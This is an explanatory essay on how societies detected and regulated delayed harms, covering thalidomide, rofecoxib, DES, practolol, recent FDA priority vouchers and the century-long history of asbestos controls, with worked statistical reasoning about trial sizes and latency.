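The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. It seemed a great improvement on barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, which are addictive and can kill in overdose. It also relieved nausea, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, the country had no effective drug law, and people could buy thalidomide there without a prescription. Companies sold it in 46 countries. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, notes that they advertised it as completely safe for as long as they sold it.

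The first public warning about thalidomide came at the end of 1960, when the British doctor Leslie Florence wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about nerve symptoms in patients who had taken the drug for eight months to two years. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, they had numbness or tingling, first in the feet and then in the hands, with cold toes, cramps and some unsteadiness.

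The letter mattered most in Washington. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and the FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist new to the agency. She thought the evidence of safety was too thin. Each time the sixty-day review period was about to end, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the period. Merrell's staff contacted her or her superiors about fifty times to press for approval. After reading Florence's letter in early 1961, she asked for proof that the drug did no harm in pregnancy, reasoning that a substance that damaged an adult's nerves might also damage a fetus. Merrell had no such proof. Kelsey did not predict that thalidomide would damage babies' limbs, but she refused to approve it without evidence that it was safe.

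Thalidomide still reached Americans, because the 1938 Act let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Merrell gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. Many of the doctors kept no proper records, so what the company called research was unlikely to reveal a hazard. The official count of affected births in the United States is 17, including some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad.

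Thalidomide harms an embryo only if the mother takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. The damage becomes visible at birth, nearly eight months later. Some babies had hands attached almost directly to the shoulder, and others had damaged ears, eyes, hearts or kidneys. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked these birth defects to the drug. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany in late November 1961, days after Lenz announced his suspicion at a medical meeting, and it was off the market in most other countries by 1962. It harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. Up to 40% of the severely affected babies died in infancy, and nobody knows how many miscarriages it caused.

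McBride's letter to the *Lancet* in December 1961 reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, against about 1.5% normally. At a rate of 20%, a study of 20 women who took the drug in the sensitive weeks would have had a 99% chance of including at least one affected baby. McBride's figure came from one doctor's patients and may be too high, but at 10% a study of 44 women would have had the same chance. Grünenthal could have discovered the hazard by following a few dozen such pregnancies before promoting the drug to pregnant women.

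It is less clear whether ordinary animal tests would have caught the danger. Grünenthal maintains that its testing met the standards of the time, and Vargesson considers it unsettled whether the disaster could have been prevented. Mice, the usual laboratory animals, are fairly insensitive to thalidomide, while rabbits and monkeys are much more sensitive. Within months of the withdrawal, a British researcher produced the limb defects in rabbits. A company that tested only mice in 1956 could therefore have missed the danger in good faith. But without studying pregnant women, nobody could honestly call the drug completely safe for them. After Florence's letter, the claim was untrue for other patients as well.

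Doctors now use thalidomide again, for a blood cancer and for a complication of leprosy, under schemes that check that patients are not pregnant. In Brazil, where leprosy is common, some patients have shared their pills, and more children have been born with the same injuries.

### The 1962 law and the phases of trials

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a bill on drug prices and regulation. News of thalidomide revived it, and in October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Companies now had to give the FDA "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The FDA had to actively approve each drug, whereas before, a drug could be sold if the agency did not object. Companies also had to notify the agency before testing a drug on people, obtain participants' consent, and report side effects after approval.

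The requirement to show that a drug works would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The FDA had used the 1938 law to keep it off the market. Only the rules on human testing dealt with what had gone wrong in the United States, where a company had distributed millions of pills for what it called research.

In 1963 the FDA divided testing into phases, a form of staged deployment. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works and for common side effects. Phase 3 usually consists of controlled trials with several hundred to about 3,000 patients. The company applies for approval only after phase 3. Phase 4 is any further study once the drug is on sale.

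Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how common a harm could be when no cases have been seen. Suppose *n* people take a drug and none suffers a certain harm. If the true rate of that harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so researchers who see no cases can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

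If a trial of 3,000 people finds no cases of a side effect, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Suppose the drug causes fatal liver failure in 1 person in 10,000. The chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 people is 74%, and the company would need to test 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it sells the drug after a clean trial of 3,000 and ten million people take it, about 1,000 of them will die of liver failure. This can happen even if neither the company nor the regulator was careless, so surveillance has to continue after the drug is released.

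The rule of three also assumes that the harm appears before the trial ends, that it can affect the kind of people who enrolled, and that doctors would recognise it as unusual. A trial of thalidomide in 3,000 men would not have shown the drug's effects in pregnancy.

### Rofecoxib

The harm from rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, looked like an ordinary illness. The drug relieved arthritis pain while causing fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older painkillers, and the FDA approved it in May 1999 after trials in roughly 5,000 people. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

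The trial that ended sales of the arthritis drug rofecoxib was testing whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo, or 1.5 against 0.78 events per 100 patients a year. Heart attacks are common in people old enough to have arthritis, so doctors could not tell which heart attacks the drug had caused. To reliably detect a doubling from 0.75% to 1.5% a year, researchers need about 3,000 people on the drug and 3,000 on placebo for a full year. Before approval, many patients had taken rofecoxib for much less time.

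Merck had a warning about rofecoxib years before 2004. In VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients published in 2000, 0.4% of those on a high dose of rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The journal's editors later reported that the published paper had left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni and colleagues, 2004) pooled the randomised trials in the order they finished and found that by the end of 2000 the combined data already showed about 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack with rofecoxib. The plausible range was wide, from 1.2 to 4.3, but all of it was above 1, the value for no difference in risk.

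David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate depends on assumptions about dose and patients' underlying risk, but even a quarter of it would be a very large harm. Merck or the FDA could have found the harm in less than the five years the drug was on the market by combining results they already had, or Merck could have run a trial in 2000 designed to measure heart risk.

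### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. From the 1940s doctors gave it to pregnant women because they believed it prevented miscarriage. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a controlled trial in which 840 women took DES and 806 took a placebo. DES did not reduce miscarriages, and a later reanalysis suggested that it increased them. Yet many doctors kept prescribing it, and the FDA did not warn against its use in pregnancy until 1971.

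In April of that year Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women, most of them in their teens, with a vaginal cancer that doctors almost never saw at that age. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. The cancers took between fifteen and twenty-two years to appear, and they harmed people who had never taken the drug themselves. Later studies put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 for exposed daughters, and found that infertility and premature labour were much more common.

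The Chicago trial would probably have missed the cancer even if doctors had followed all of its roughly 400 exposed daughters for twenty years, since the chance of seeing no cases was about 67%. But doctors did not need to know about the cancer to stop using DES in 1953. A drug with no benefit is not worth any risk, including risks nobody has discovered yet, just as X-rays were not worth using to fit shoes. This is the strongest reason for requiring companies to prove that a drug works. A trial can show benefit in a year or two with a few hundred or thousand patients, but ruling out late harm may take a generation.

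### The drug lag

Proving that a drug works also takes time, while sick people wait. In the early 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs that reached the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. Britain had also tightened its controls after thalidomide but relied much less on formal proof of effectiveness. Drugs that reached both countries generally reached Britain first, and nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Wardell called the difference the *drug lag*.

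Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure the law's whole cost. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he counted about 41 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and about 16 a year after it, whereas a model based on market growth predicted no fall. He then asked whether the missing drugs were mostly useless. He reasoned that if many useless drugs had been reaching the market before 1962, doctors would have tried them and then stopped prescribing them, so sales of new drugs would typically have dropped after the first few years. He found little sign of such a drop. He concluded that the law had blocked good and bad drugs alike, and that its net cost to patients was about 6% of what they spent on drugs.

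A later comparison with Britain weakens Peltzman's estimate. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also fell threefold in Britain, which had no such law. On these figures, the law could account for a halving of American output per research dollar but hardly for the whole drop. Britain is an imperfect comparison, though, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and so had to meet American rules.

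The FDA also reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051, nearly a third, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades, which suggests they are much worse at spotting useless drugs than Peltzman assumed. Doctors who prescribed DES after 1953, for example, saw most of their patients carry healthy babies to term, as most would have done without the drug.

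The lag Wardell described was real, and the United States eventually acted on it. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide within set deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were approved in this period and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later or to need a severe warning. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two results are compatible, since hurried decisions can be worse on average and still do less harm than waiting.

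The 1962 law therefore explains only part of the drug lag. Much of the delay that Wardell measured came from slow reviewing, and the United States removed that delay while still requiring proof.

### Practolol

Practolol was Wardell's favourite example of a drug that Americans were missing, and his opponents later used it as an example too. It is a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and reduces its need for oxygen. The British company ICI began selling it in 1970. Unlike the older beta-blocker propranolol, it acted mainly on the heart and seldom narrowed the airways, so doctors could more safely give it to patients with asthma.

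In 1974 and 1975 British specialists reported that some patients on practolol had developed a scaly rash, scarred and very dry eyes, and in some cases a thickening of the membrane around the bowel, which could cause a blockage. Some patients lost their sight and some died. ICI's animal tests had not shown these effects. After thalidomide, Britain had set up a scheme for doctors to report side effects on yellow cards, but doctors had rarely connected dry eyes with a heart drug. Large numbers of reports came in only after the specialists published their findings. ICI stopped general sales in 1975 and eventually compensated more than a thousand people.

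In the same year, a trial of 3,038 heart attack survivors showed that practolol saved lives. Heart disease killed 47 patients on practolol and 73 on placebo, or about 17 fewer for every 1,000 people treated. In 1981, Norwegian researchers got an even better result with timolol, another beta-blocker, which did not cause the eye and skin disease. In their trial of 1,884 patients, 98 died on timolol and 152 on placebo. The FDA then approved timolol for use after a heart attack.

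Wardell estimated in the 1970s that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. With the effect seen in the practolol trial, doctors would have had to treat nearly 600,000 heart attack survivors a year to reach that number, which is not realistic. With the effect of timolol, about 170,000 would have been enough. His estimate was too high for practolol but plausible for beta-blockers as a class, and thousands of Americans probably died because none was yet approved for use after heart attacks. Some of those deaths could have been avoided even under the FDA's rules, because American doctors could already prescribe propranolol, which the agency had approved for other heart conditions.

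American caution spared patients the injuries that practolol caused, but it also contributed to a delay in a treatment that worked. Britain gained experience with beta-blockers earlier, but practolol injured over a thousand people there, many of whom could have taken propranolol instead. Earlier sale with a register of the first 20,000 or so patients might have kept most of the benefit and revealed the eye disease sooner.

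### Faster reviews in 2025 and 2026

According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), the FDA usually aims to complete a standard review within ten months of accepting an application and a priority review within six. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promised a decision in one to two months for products that served national priorities. These included lower prices and manufacturing in the United States as well as unmet medical needs. The legal standard for approval stayed the same, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

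McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that by November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The approvals include the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness and a two-drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The combination cut the risk of death by 54% in its trial, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. A delay of half a year is a serious loss for patients with such a cancer.

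The programme's measured speed depends on when counting starts. BioSpace reports that the first four approvals all met the two-month target. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that opposes the programme, counted from the announcement of each voucher and found an average of 102 days for the first seven (CSPI, 2026). Part of the difference is preparation time, since the FDA's *FAQs Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* describes about 60 days of work before the company submits its full application.

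The reviewers did not approve every drug quickly. In January 2026 Reuters reported that they had delayed a decision on a diabetes drug by more than a month, partly because of a death that they attributed to treatment. In February they rejected a drug for a rare blood disorder after a four-month review. But Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, cites anonymous staff who said that senior officials told those reviewing an obesity pill that they could skip some regulatory steps, even though data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing. A fifth of the FDA drug centre's staff had left within a year, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency was still short of staff in November.

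It is too early to know whether the faster approvals were less safe. The first came in December 2025, for an antibiotic that the FDA had originally approved in 2002, and hazards can take years to appear. Merck sold rofecoxib for more than five years before withdrawing it. CSPI cites a study of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, in which those that went through the FDA's older fast routes had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. But such drugs often treat serious diseases and reach the market after smaller trials, so quick review may not explain the whole difference.

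A shorter review risks missing problems already in the company's file, such as the heart attacks in the rofecoxib trials. It does not reduce the number of people in the trials, so the limit set by the rule of three stays the same. The FDA's separate decision to accept one main trial instead of its customary two could matter more for rare harms. If that halves the number of people tested from 3,000 to 1,500, trials that find no harm will rule out only harms more common than 1 in 500.

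The voucher programme may already be over. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the FDA has shelved the programme, though the health department denies this. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting.

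## Asbestos: a hazard known early and controlled late

By 1962 American law required drug makers to test a medicine before selling it, but no such rule covered the materials workers handled. Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine fibres. It resists fire and acid, and mills can spin it into yarn and weave it into cloth. Miners began digging white asbestos at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. Mines elsewhere later supplied blue and brown asbestos, which many scientists consider more dangerous.

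Breathing in the fibres can cause three main diseases. *Asbestosis* is a scarring of the lungs that slowly leaves a person short of breath and can kill. Lung cancer tends to appear 20 to 25 years after first exposure. *Mesothelioma*, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40 years on average to appear and usually kills within a year of the first symptoms. British doctors had linked asbestos to asbestosis by the 1920s, to lung cancer by the 1950s and to mesothelioma by the 1960s. In 1969, British dust limits still dealt only with asbestosis.

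### The first warnings

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust injured the people who breathed it. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found the particles sharp, jagged and glass-like. Deane's superior, Adelaide Anderson, described a factory where people sifted and mixed asbestos by hand with no ventilation. In *Asbestos*, their chapter of the European Environment Agency's study, Gee and Greenberg count Deane's report as the first early warning.

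A year later Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man with badly scarred lungs. The man had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, the first ten in the carding room, where machines comb the fibres. He said that ten people had worked there when he arrived, and that the other nine had died at about thirty. He died in 1900.

Murray had only the patient's word for the nine deaths, but if the story was true, they were far more than chance would explain. If each of the ten had a 1% chance of dying in any year, which was high for people in their twenties even then, each would have had about a 13% chance of dying within fourteen years. The chance of nine or more deaths among the ten would be around one in ten million. Tuberculosis could have spread through the room and killed several of them, so the story did not prove that asbestos was to blame. But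 an inspector with the factory's wage book and the local register of deaths could have checked the story within days.

In 1906 Murray described the case to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases. He said he had heard that firms now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. That same year a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in an asbestos textile mill and described equipment that could capture the dust at its source, but his superiors largely ignored him.

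In *Too little, too late?*, the historian Peter Bartrip (1998) argues that later writers have judged the British inspectors unfairly. He points out that the early warnings were a few sentences scattered through very long documents. Anderson's comments on asbestos in 1899 took up less than six lines of a 536-page annual report, and the leading textbooks on occupational disease hardly mentioned the mineral. Asbestosis develops slowly and resembles tuberculosis, and sick workers left the industry, so inspectors never met them. The British industry employed only 3,762 people in 1921. On this view, historians who pick out the asbestos sentences show the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured.

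By 1906 the government had good reason to count asbestos deaths and require fans, although Bartrip is right that the evidence did not yet justify a ban or even detailed national rules. Deane had written that only comparative death statistics would give convincing proof, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. The government's inquiry could have ordered them. The industry's small size, which helps explain why people overlooked the disease, would also have made a register of its workers cheap to compile. Ventilation was practical too, since Anderson praised the exhaust system at one large Lancashire works that same year.

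The Factory Department looked again in 1917, found no new evidence and took no action. In 1918 a US government bulletin reported that American and Canadian insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that conditions in the industry were harmful. The insurers had no better science than the Factory Department, but they needed less proof because a claim from a sick worker could cost them much more than the premium they lost by refusing a healthy one. Regulators had the opposite incentive, because manufacturers would complain at once about an unnecessary rule, while sick workers were hard to see.

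### The 1930 study and the 1931 rules

Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers' asbestos factory in Rochdale, died in 1924. Her doctor said he saw ten or twelve such cases a year. The pathologist William Cooke described her lungs in the *British Medical Journal* and later gave the disease its name. In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer told the Factory Department about another patient, and the department began investigating the next month.

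Edward Merewether, a government doctor, examined 363 workers for the medical half of Merewether and Price (1930), *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*. He found asbestosis, which can be fatal, in 95 of them, or 26%. According to Gee and Greenberg, none of those with less than four years in the industry had it, while 66% of those with twenty years or more did. The Independent puts the figure for the longest-serving group at 80%.

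Merewether and Price explained why asbestosis had escaped notice. Healthy lungs have a large reserve capacity, so a worker feels nothing until scar tissue has used it up, and then declines quickly. They found that spinners, who worked in relatively little dust, developed asbestosis less often, later and more mildly. They concluded that factories would have to bring their dust below the level of the spinning rooms to stop the disease from fully developing within a working lifetime.

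In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust, with medical checks and compensation. As Bartrip says, that was quick, only three years after the Glasgow case. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process. They did not protect the laggers who wrapped pipes and boilers in asbestos, or the builders who cut asbestos boards. The government also barely enforced them, bringing two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to his critics, Bartrip accepts that the rules did not go far enough, but says this is clear only with hindsight.

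By 1930 it was fairly clear that strict, enforced dust control was justified wherever people handled asbestos, although no one had yet shown that asbestos caused cancer. Merewether and Price's report that year showed that the risk of asbestosis rose with the amount of dust and the years spent breathing it, and the dust affects lungs the same way in a shipyard as in a mill. The report also described ways of controlling dust, and governments could have required them and sent inspectors to check that firms complied. Those controls would have reduced the cancers as well.

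### The evidence on cancer

Doctors in several countries reported lung cancer in people with asbestosis during the 1930s. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that German scientists produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled asbestos, and that in 1943 Germany began to compensate workers who had both asbestosis and lung cancer. *Protecting the workers* reports that by the 1940s the leading asbestos firms also knew that an unusually high number of their workers were dying of lung cancer.

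In 1953 Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths at its Rochdale factory. He followed 113 men who had worked in the dusty areas for at least twenty years. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected from death rates among men of the same ages in the general population. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. The British government did not compensate workers for lung cancer caused by asbestos for another thirty years, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

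Smoking made it harder to see that asbestos caused lung cancer. As more men smoked, the disease became common everywhere, and a doctor could attribute almost any case to cigarettes. A later American study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 5, smoking alone by about 10, and the two together by more than 50.

Mesothelioma was easier to trace because it is normally rare. In the 1950s a doctor in a South African asbestos mining district noticed several cases and sent samples to the pathologist J. C. Wagner. The two men toured the area and asked families and workmates about each patient's past. They found earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of the 47 cases. Many of the patients had never worked in a mine, and some had played on the waste heaps as children. Wagner published his findings in 1960. His cases suggested that a few months of exposure could be enough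 to cause mesothelioma, whereas asbestosis and lung cancer usually needed ten years or more.

Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, studied building insulation workers, a group the British rules had left out. In *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964) traced 632 of them who had joined the trade before 1943. Their exposure was fairly light and intermittent, yet by the end of 1962, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when 6.6 such deaths were expected. In 1965 Newhouse and Thompson reported on 76 cases of mesothelioma in London. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

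These studies undid the main argument for controlled use, because fans in a factory cannot protect a joiner sawing asbestos board in a stairwell or a woman washing her husband's overalls. By 1965 a government could no longer reasonably expect to make asbestos safe by regulating factories. Governments and firms still let use grow. Germany doubled its consumption in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*, and much of Britain's heaviest use also came after 1960.

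### Two errors that made the dust look safe

Gee and Greenberg call one of the errors behind this delay the "latency lacuna". Suppose a factory halves its dust in 1933. To learn whether the new level causes cancer, doctors need workers who have breathed only that level, but their lung cancers will not appear in any number until about 1955, and their mesotheliomas not until the 1970s. Meanwhile, nearly every case doctors see comes from the older, thicker dust, so the manager can truthfully say that it reflects conditions that no longer exist. By the 1970s the factory has cut its dust again, and the manager can repeat the argument, which nobody can ever refute with the cases available at the time.

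For most of the century, people argued that better dust control had reduced or removed the danger of asbestos. Murray made an early version of this argument in 1906, when he remarked that firms were now taking trouble over dust. In 1964, researchers who had continued the study of the Rochdale factory suggested that the danger to life there might have disappeared completely. But by 1961 only 198 men had worked there for twenty years or more, and most of those who had started under the 1931 rules had not been followed long enough to reveal a cancer that takes decades to appear.

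The argument is partly right, because less dust does mean less disease. The death rate of X-ray workers fell nearly to zero after they learned to shield themselves, and in Britain people who began work after asbestos controls tightened have died of mesothelioma much less often than those who started earlier. The mistake is to conclude that a safer level of exposure is safe. A better method is to measure how risk rises with dose in people with heavy past exposure, and to assume that the same relationship holds at lower doses until someone shows otherwise. If harm is proportional to dose, halving the dust would still leave half the deaths.

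This method also has pitfalls, as the British limit of 1969 shows. According to *Asbestos and disease*, scientists estimated that a total exposure of 100 fibre-years per cubic centimetre of air would give asbestosis to 1% of workers. Dividing this by a working life of 50 years gave a limit of 2 fibres per cubic centimetre. In 1978 the epidemiologist Julian Peto told a government committee that about 10% of workers would develop asbestosis at that level. The calculation also left out cancer, although Doll's study had appeared fourteen years earlier and Wagner's nine years earlier.

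The *healthy survivor fallacy* is the mistake of judging a hazard by the people who remain, leaving out those it has killed or disabled. Suppose 100 people start work in a dusty mill. Over twenty years the dust kills 30 of them and makes another 20 too ill to work. Of the 50 still working, 10 have early signs of disease. A casual visitor might see no illness and conclude that the mill is harmless. A doctor who examines the 50 would find 20% of them affected, when the real figure for the original 100 is 60%.

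Judging a trade's safety by its surviving workers is a fallacy because it leaves out those who died. Deane described this in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it. In 1952 the Turner Brothers company doctor visited the Canadian mines and reported being assured that many men over 70 were still vigorous and working there. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers pointed to the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party.

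Even Merewether's careful study had this weakness, since all but one of the people he examined were at work that day. He may have underestimated the risk to a career worker, although his sample also had a larger share of long-serving workers than the industry did, which inflated the overall rate of 26%. Researchers can avoid this weakness by starting from a list of everyone who ever joined and finding out what happened to each of them, as Doll did. When an asbestos company refused Selikoff its records, he used a trade union's membership list instead.

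### What asbestos was good for

Asbestos also saved lives. Theatre fires killed 2,216 people worldwide in the 1870s and 1880s, and a writer in 1919 claimed that asbestos could have saved 95% of them. Asbestos lagging on boilers saved fuel, and asbestos brake linings helped vehicles stop, although they also let people drive faster. The industry also provided jobs, and Turner Brothers' profits reached almost £9 million in 1965.

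In 1967 the *Lancet* cited these benefits in arguing against a total ban, because "asbestos can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". The question was sensible, but the journal got the numbers wrong. In the 2010s mesothelioma alone killed about 2,500 people a year in Britain, more than the fires killed worldwide in two decades. Asbestos doubtless prevented many other fire deaths that nobody counted. But it should be compared with the next best material, as chloroform should be with ether, and the *Lancet* offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable.

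Asbestos was replaceable for many purposes. Gee and Greenberg report that many American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and that substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. The substitutes spread slowly, partly because asbestos cartels worked against them and partly because asbestos was cheap, as its price did not include the cost of the disease it caused. Switching also carried a risk, because any fibre as long, thin and durable as asbestos is likely to cause cancer too, but mineral wool and glass fibre appear to be much less dangerous.

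Asbestos was hard to replace in a few uses. When France banned it in 1997, the law allowed temporary exemptions, reviewed every year, where no safer substitute worked. Britain could have passed a similar law in 1965, and it would have answered the *Lancet*'s objection. Fire protection in a ship's engine room might have qualified for an exemption for some years, but pipe lagging in a hospital would not have. Sweden's experience shows that an industrial country could cut back quickly. It banned blue asbestos in 1973, and its total imports fell rapidly in the first half of the 1970s, according to *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986*.

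### Deaths fifty years after the imports

British asbestos use was heaviest between 1950 and 1980. Gee and Greenberg (2001) compared a graph of the country's asbestos imports with Peto's forecast of mesothelioma deaths and found that the peaks were 50 to 60 years apart. Deaths since then fit the lower end of that range. *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, shows that deaths levelled off at around 2,500 a year in the 2010s, about 50 years after the middle of the period of heavy use. They fell to 2,146 in 2024, and HSE expects them to keep falling through the 2030s.

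The gap between the peaks is longer than the 40-year average latency that doctors calculated from earlier patients. The same effect probably misled Hesse about X-ray cancers in 1911, when he could count only the cases that had developed quickly. More than 70% of Britons who now die of mesothelioma are over 75.

In the early 1970s, when asbestos use was near its height, mesothelioma killed only about 250 people a year in Britain. A minister who judged the danger by that death toll would have underestimated it tenfold. Nothing done in 1975 could have prevented most of the deaths over the next thirty years, because those people had already breathed in the fibres.

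The best-known estimate of the harm caused by the delay comes from the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, and costs of 67 billion guilders. In 1999 a study by Heerings for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of those people and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. That is about 1,200 victims for each year of delay. The other 18,600 would have fallen ill anyway, mostly from exposure before 1965.

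Greenpeace was campaigning against hazardous materials, and the estimate is probably high because some uses had no good substitute in 1965. Even if the true number was half as large, the delay harmed 17,000 people in a small country. A ban with exemptions would have prevented most of that harm at modest cost.

The delay in controlling asbestos also hurt companies. Johns Manville, then the largest asbestos company in the world, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims against it, although it was still profitable. One of its former directors later wrote that medical research, clear warnings and serious dust control would have saved lives and probably the business. The managers who could have funded these measures in the 1940s had little reason to, since the claims would arrive after they retired.

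### Asbestos left in buildings

A ban stops people from adding asbestos to buildings but leaves what is already there. Britain's offices, schools, hospitals and homes still contain large amounts of it. This is an unusually stubborn form of lock-in. Cars, Collingridge's example, are expensive to change because other technologies have come to depend on them. Hardly anything depends on old asbestos lagging, but removing it costs a great deal and can release the fibres. A single strand just visible to the eye contains about two million finer ones, which rubbing can set free. Owners therefore often seal the material and leave it until they demolish the building. Britain has licensed removal contractors since the 1980s.

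Asbestos has killed some people who never chose to work with it. A surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 had walked as a student through tunnels under the Middlesex Hospital in London, where the pipe lagging was damaged. The surgeon's family received £1.15 million in 2000. HSE notes that teachers and office workers appear on mesothelioma death certificates relatively more often than nurses or sales staff. This may mean that they were exposed to more asbestos at work, even after 1980, but the difference could also partly reflect exposure at home or in childhood.

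Builders have suffered most. A British study attributed about 46% of mesotheliomas among men born in the 1940s to building work, and 17% to carpentry alone. HSE thinks a main reason was that builders widely installed insulation board containing brown asbestos for fire protection. The risk from buildings has fallen since. Among people born between 1945 and 1965, researchers found fewer asbestos fibres in the lungs of each later birth group, and they found fewer still in people born after 1965.

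### The bans, and production today

In 1982 a British television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma after a few months' work at a Yorkshire asbestos factory. Under public pressure, the government tightened the dust limits and required removal contractors to be licensed. By 1986 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded that all three types of asbestos cause cancer and that no safe level was known. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, which took effect in 1999, a century after Deane's report. The European Union agreed to a ban in the same period and gave its members until 2005 to apply it. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. The appeal judges held that a government may base a health rule on the views of respected scientists even if they are in the minority.

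HSE estimates that asbestos diseases still kill around 5,000 people a year in Britain, according to *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026) from UKATA, a trade body for asbestos training.

The United States took longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck the ban down in 1991. American firms had largely stopped using asbestos anyway, because of lawsuits and better materials. *Asbestos* (Flanagan 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, reports that consumption fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to 50 tonnes in 2025, when only plants that make chlorine still used it. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of white asbestos, with deadlines as late as 2037 for gaskets used in disposing of nuclear material.

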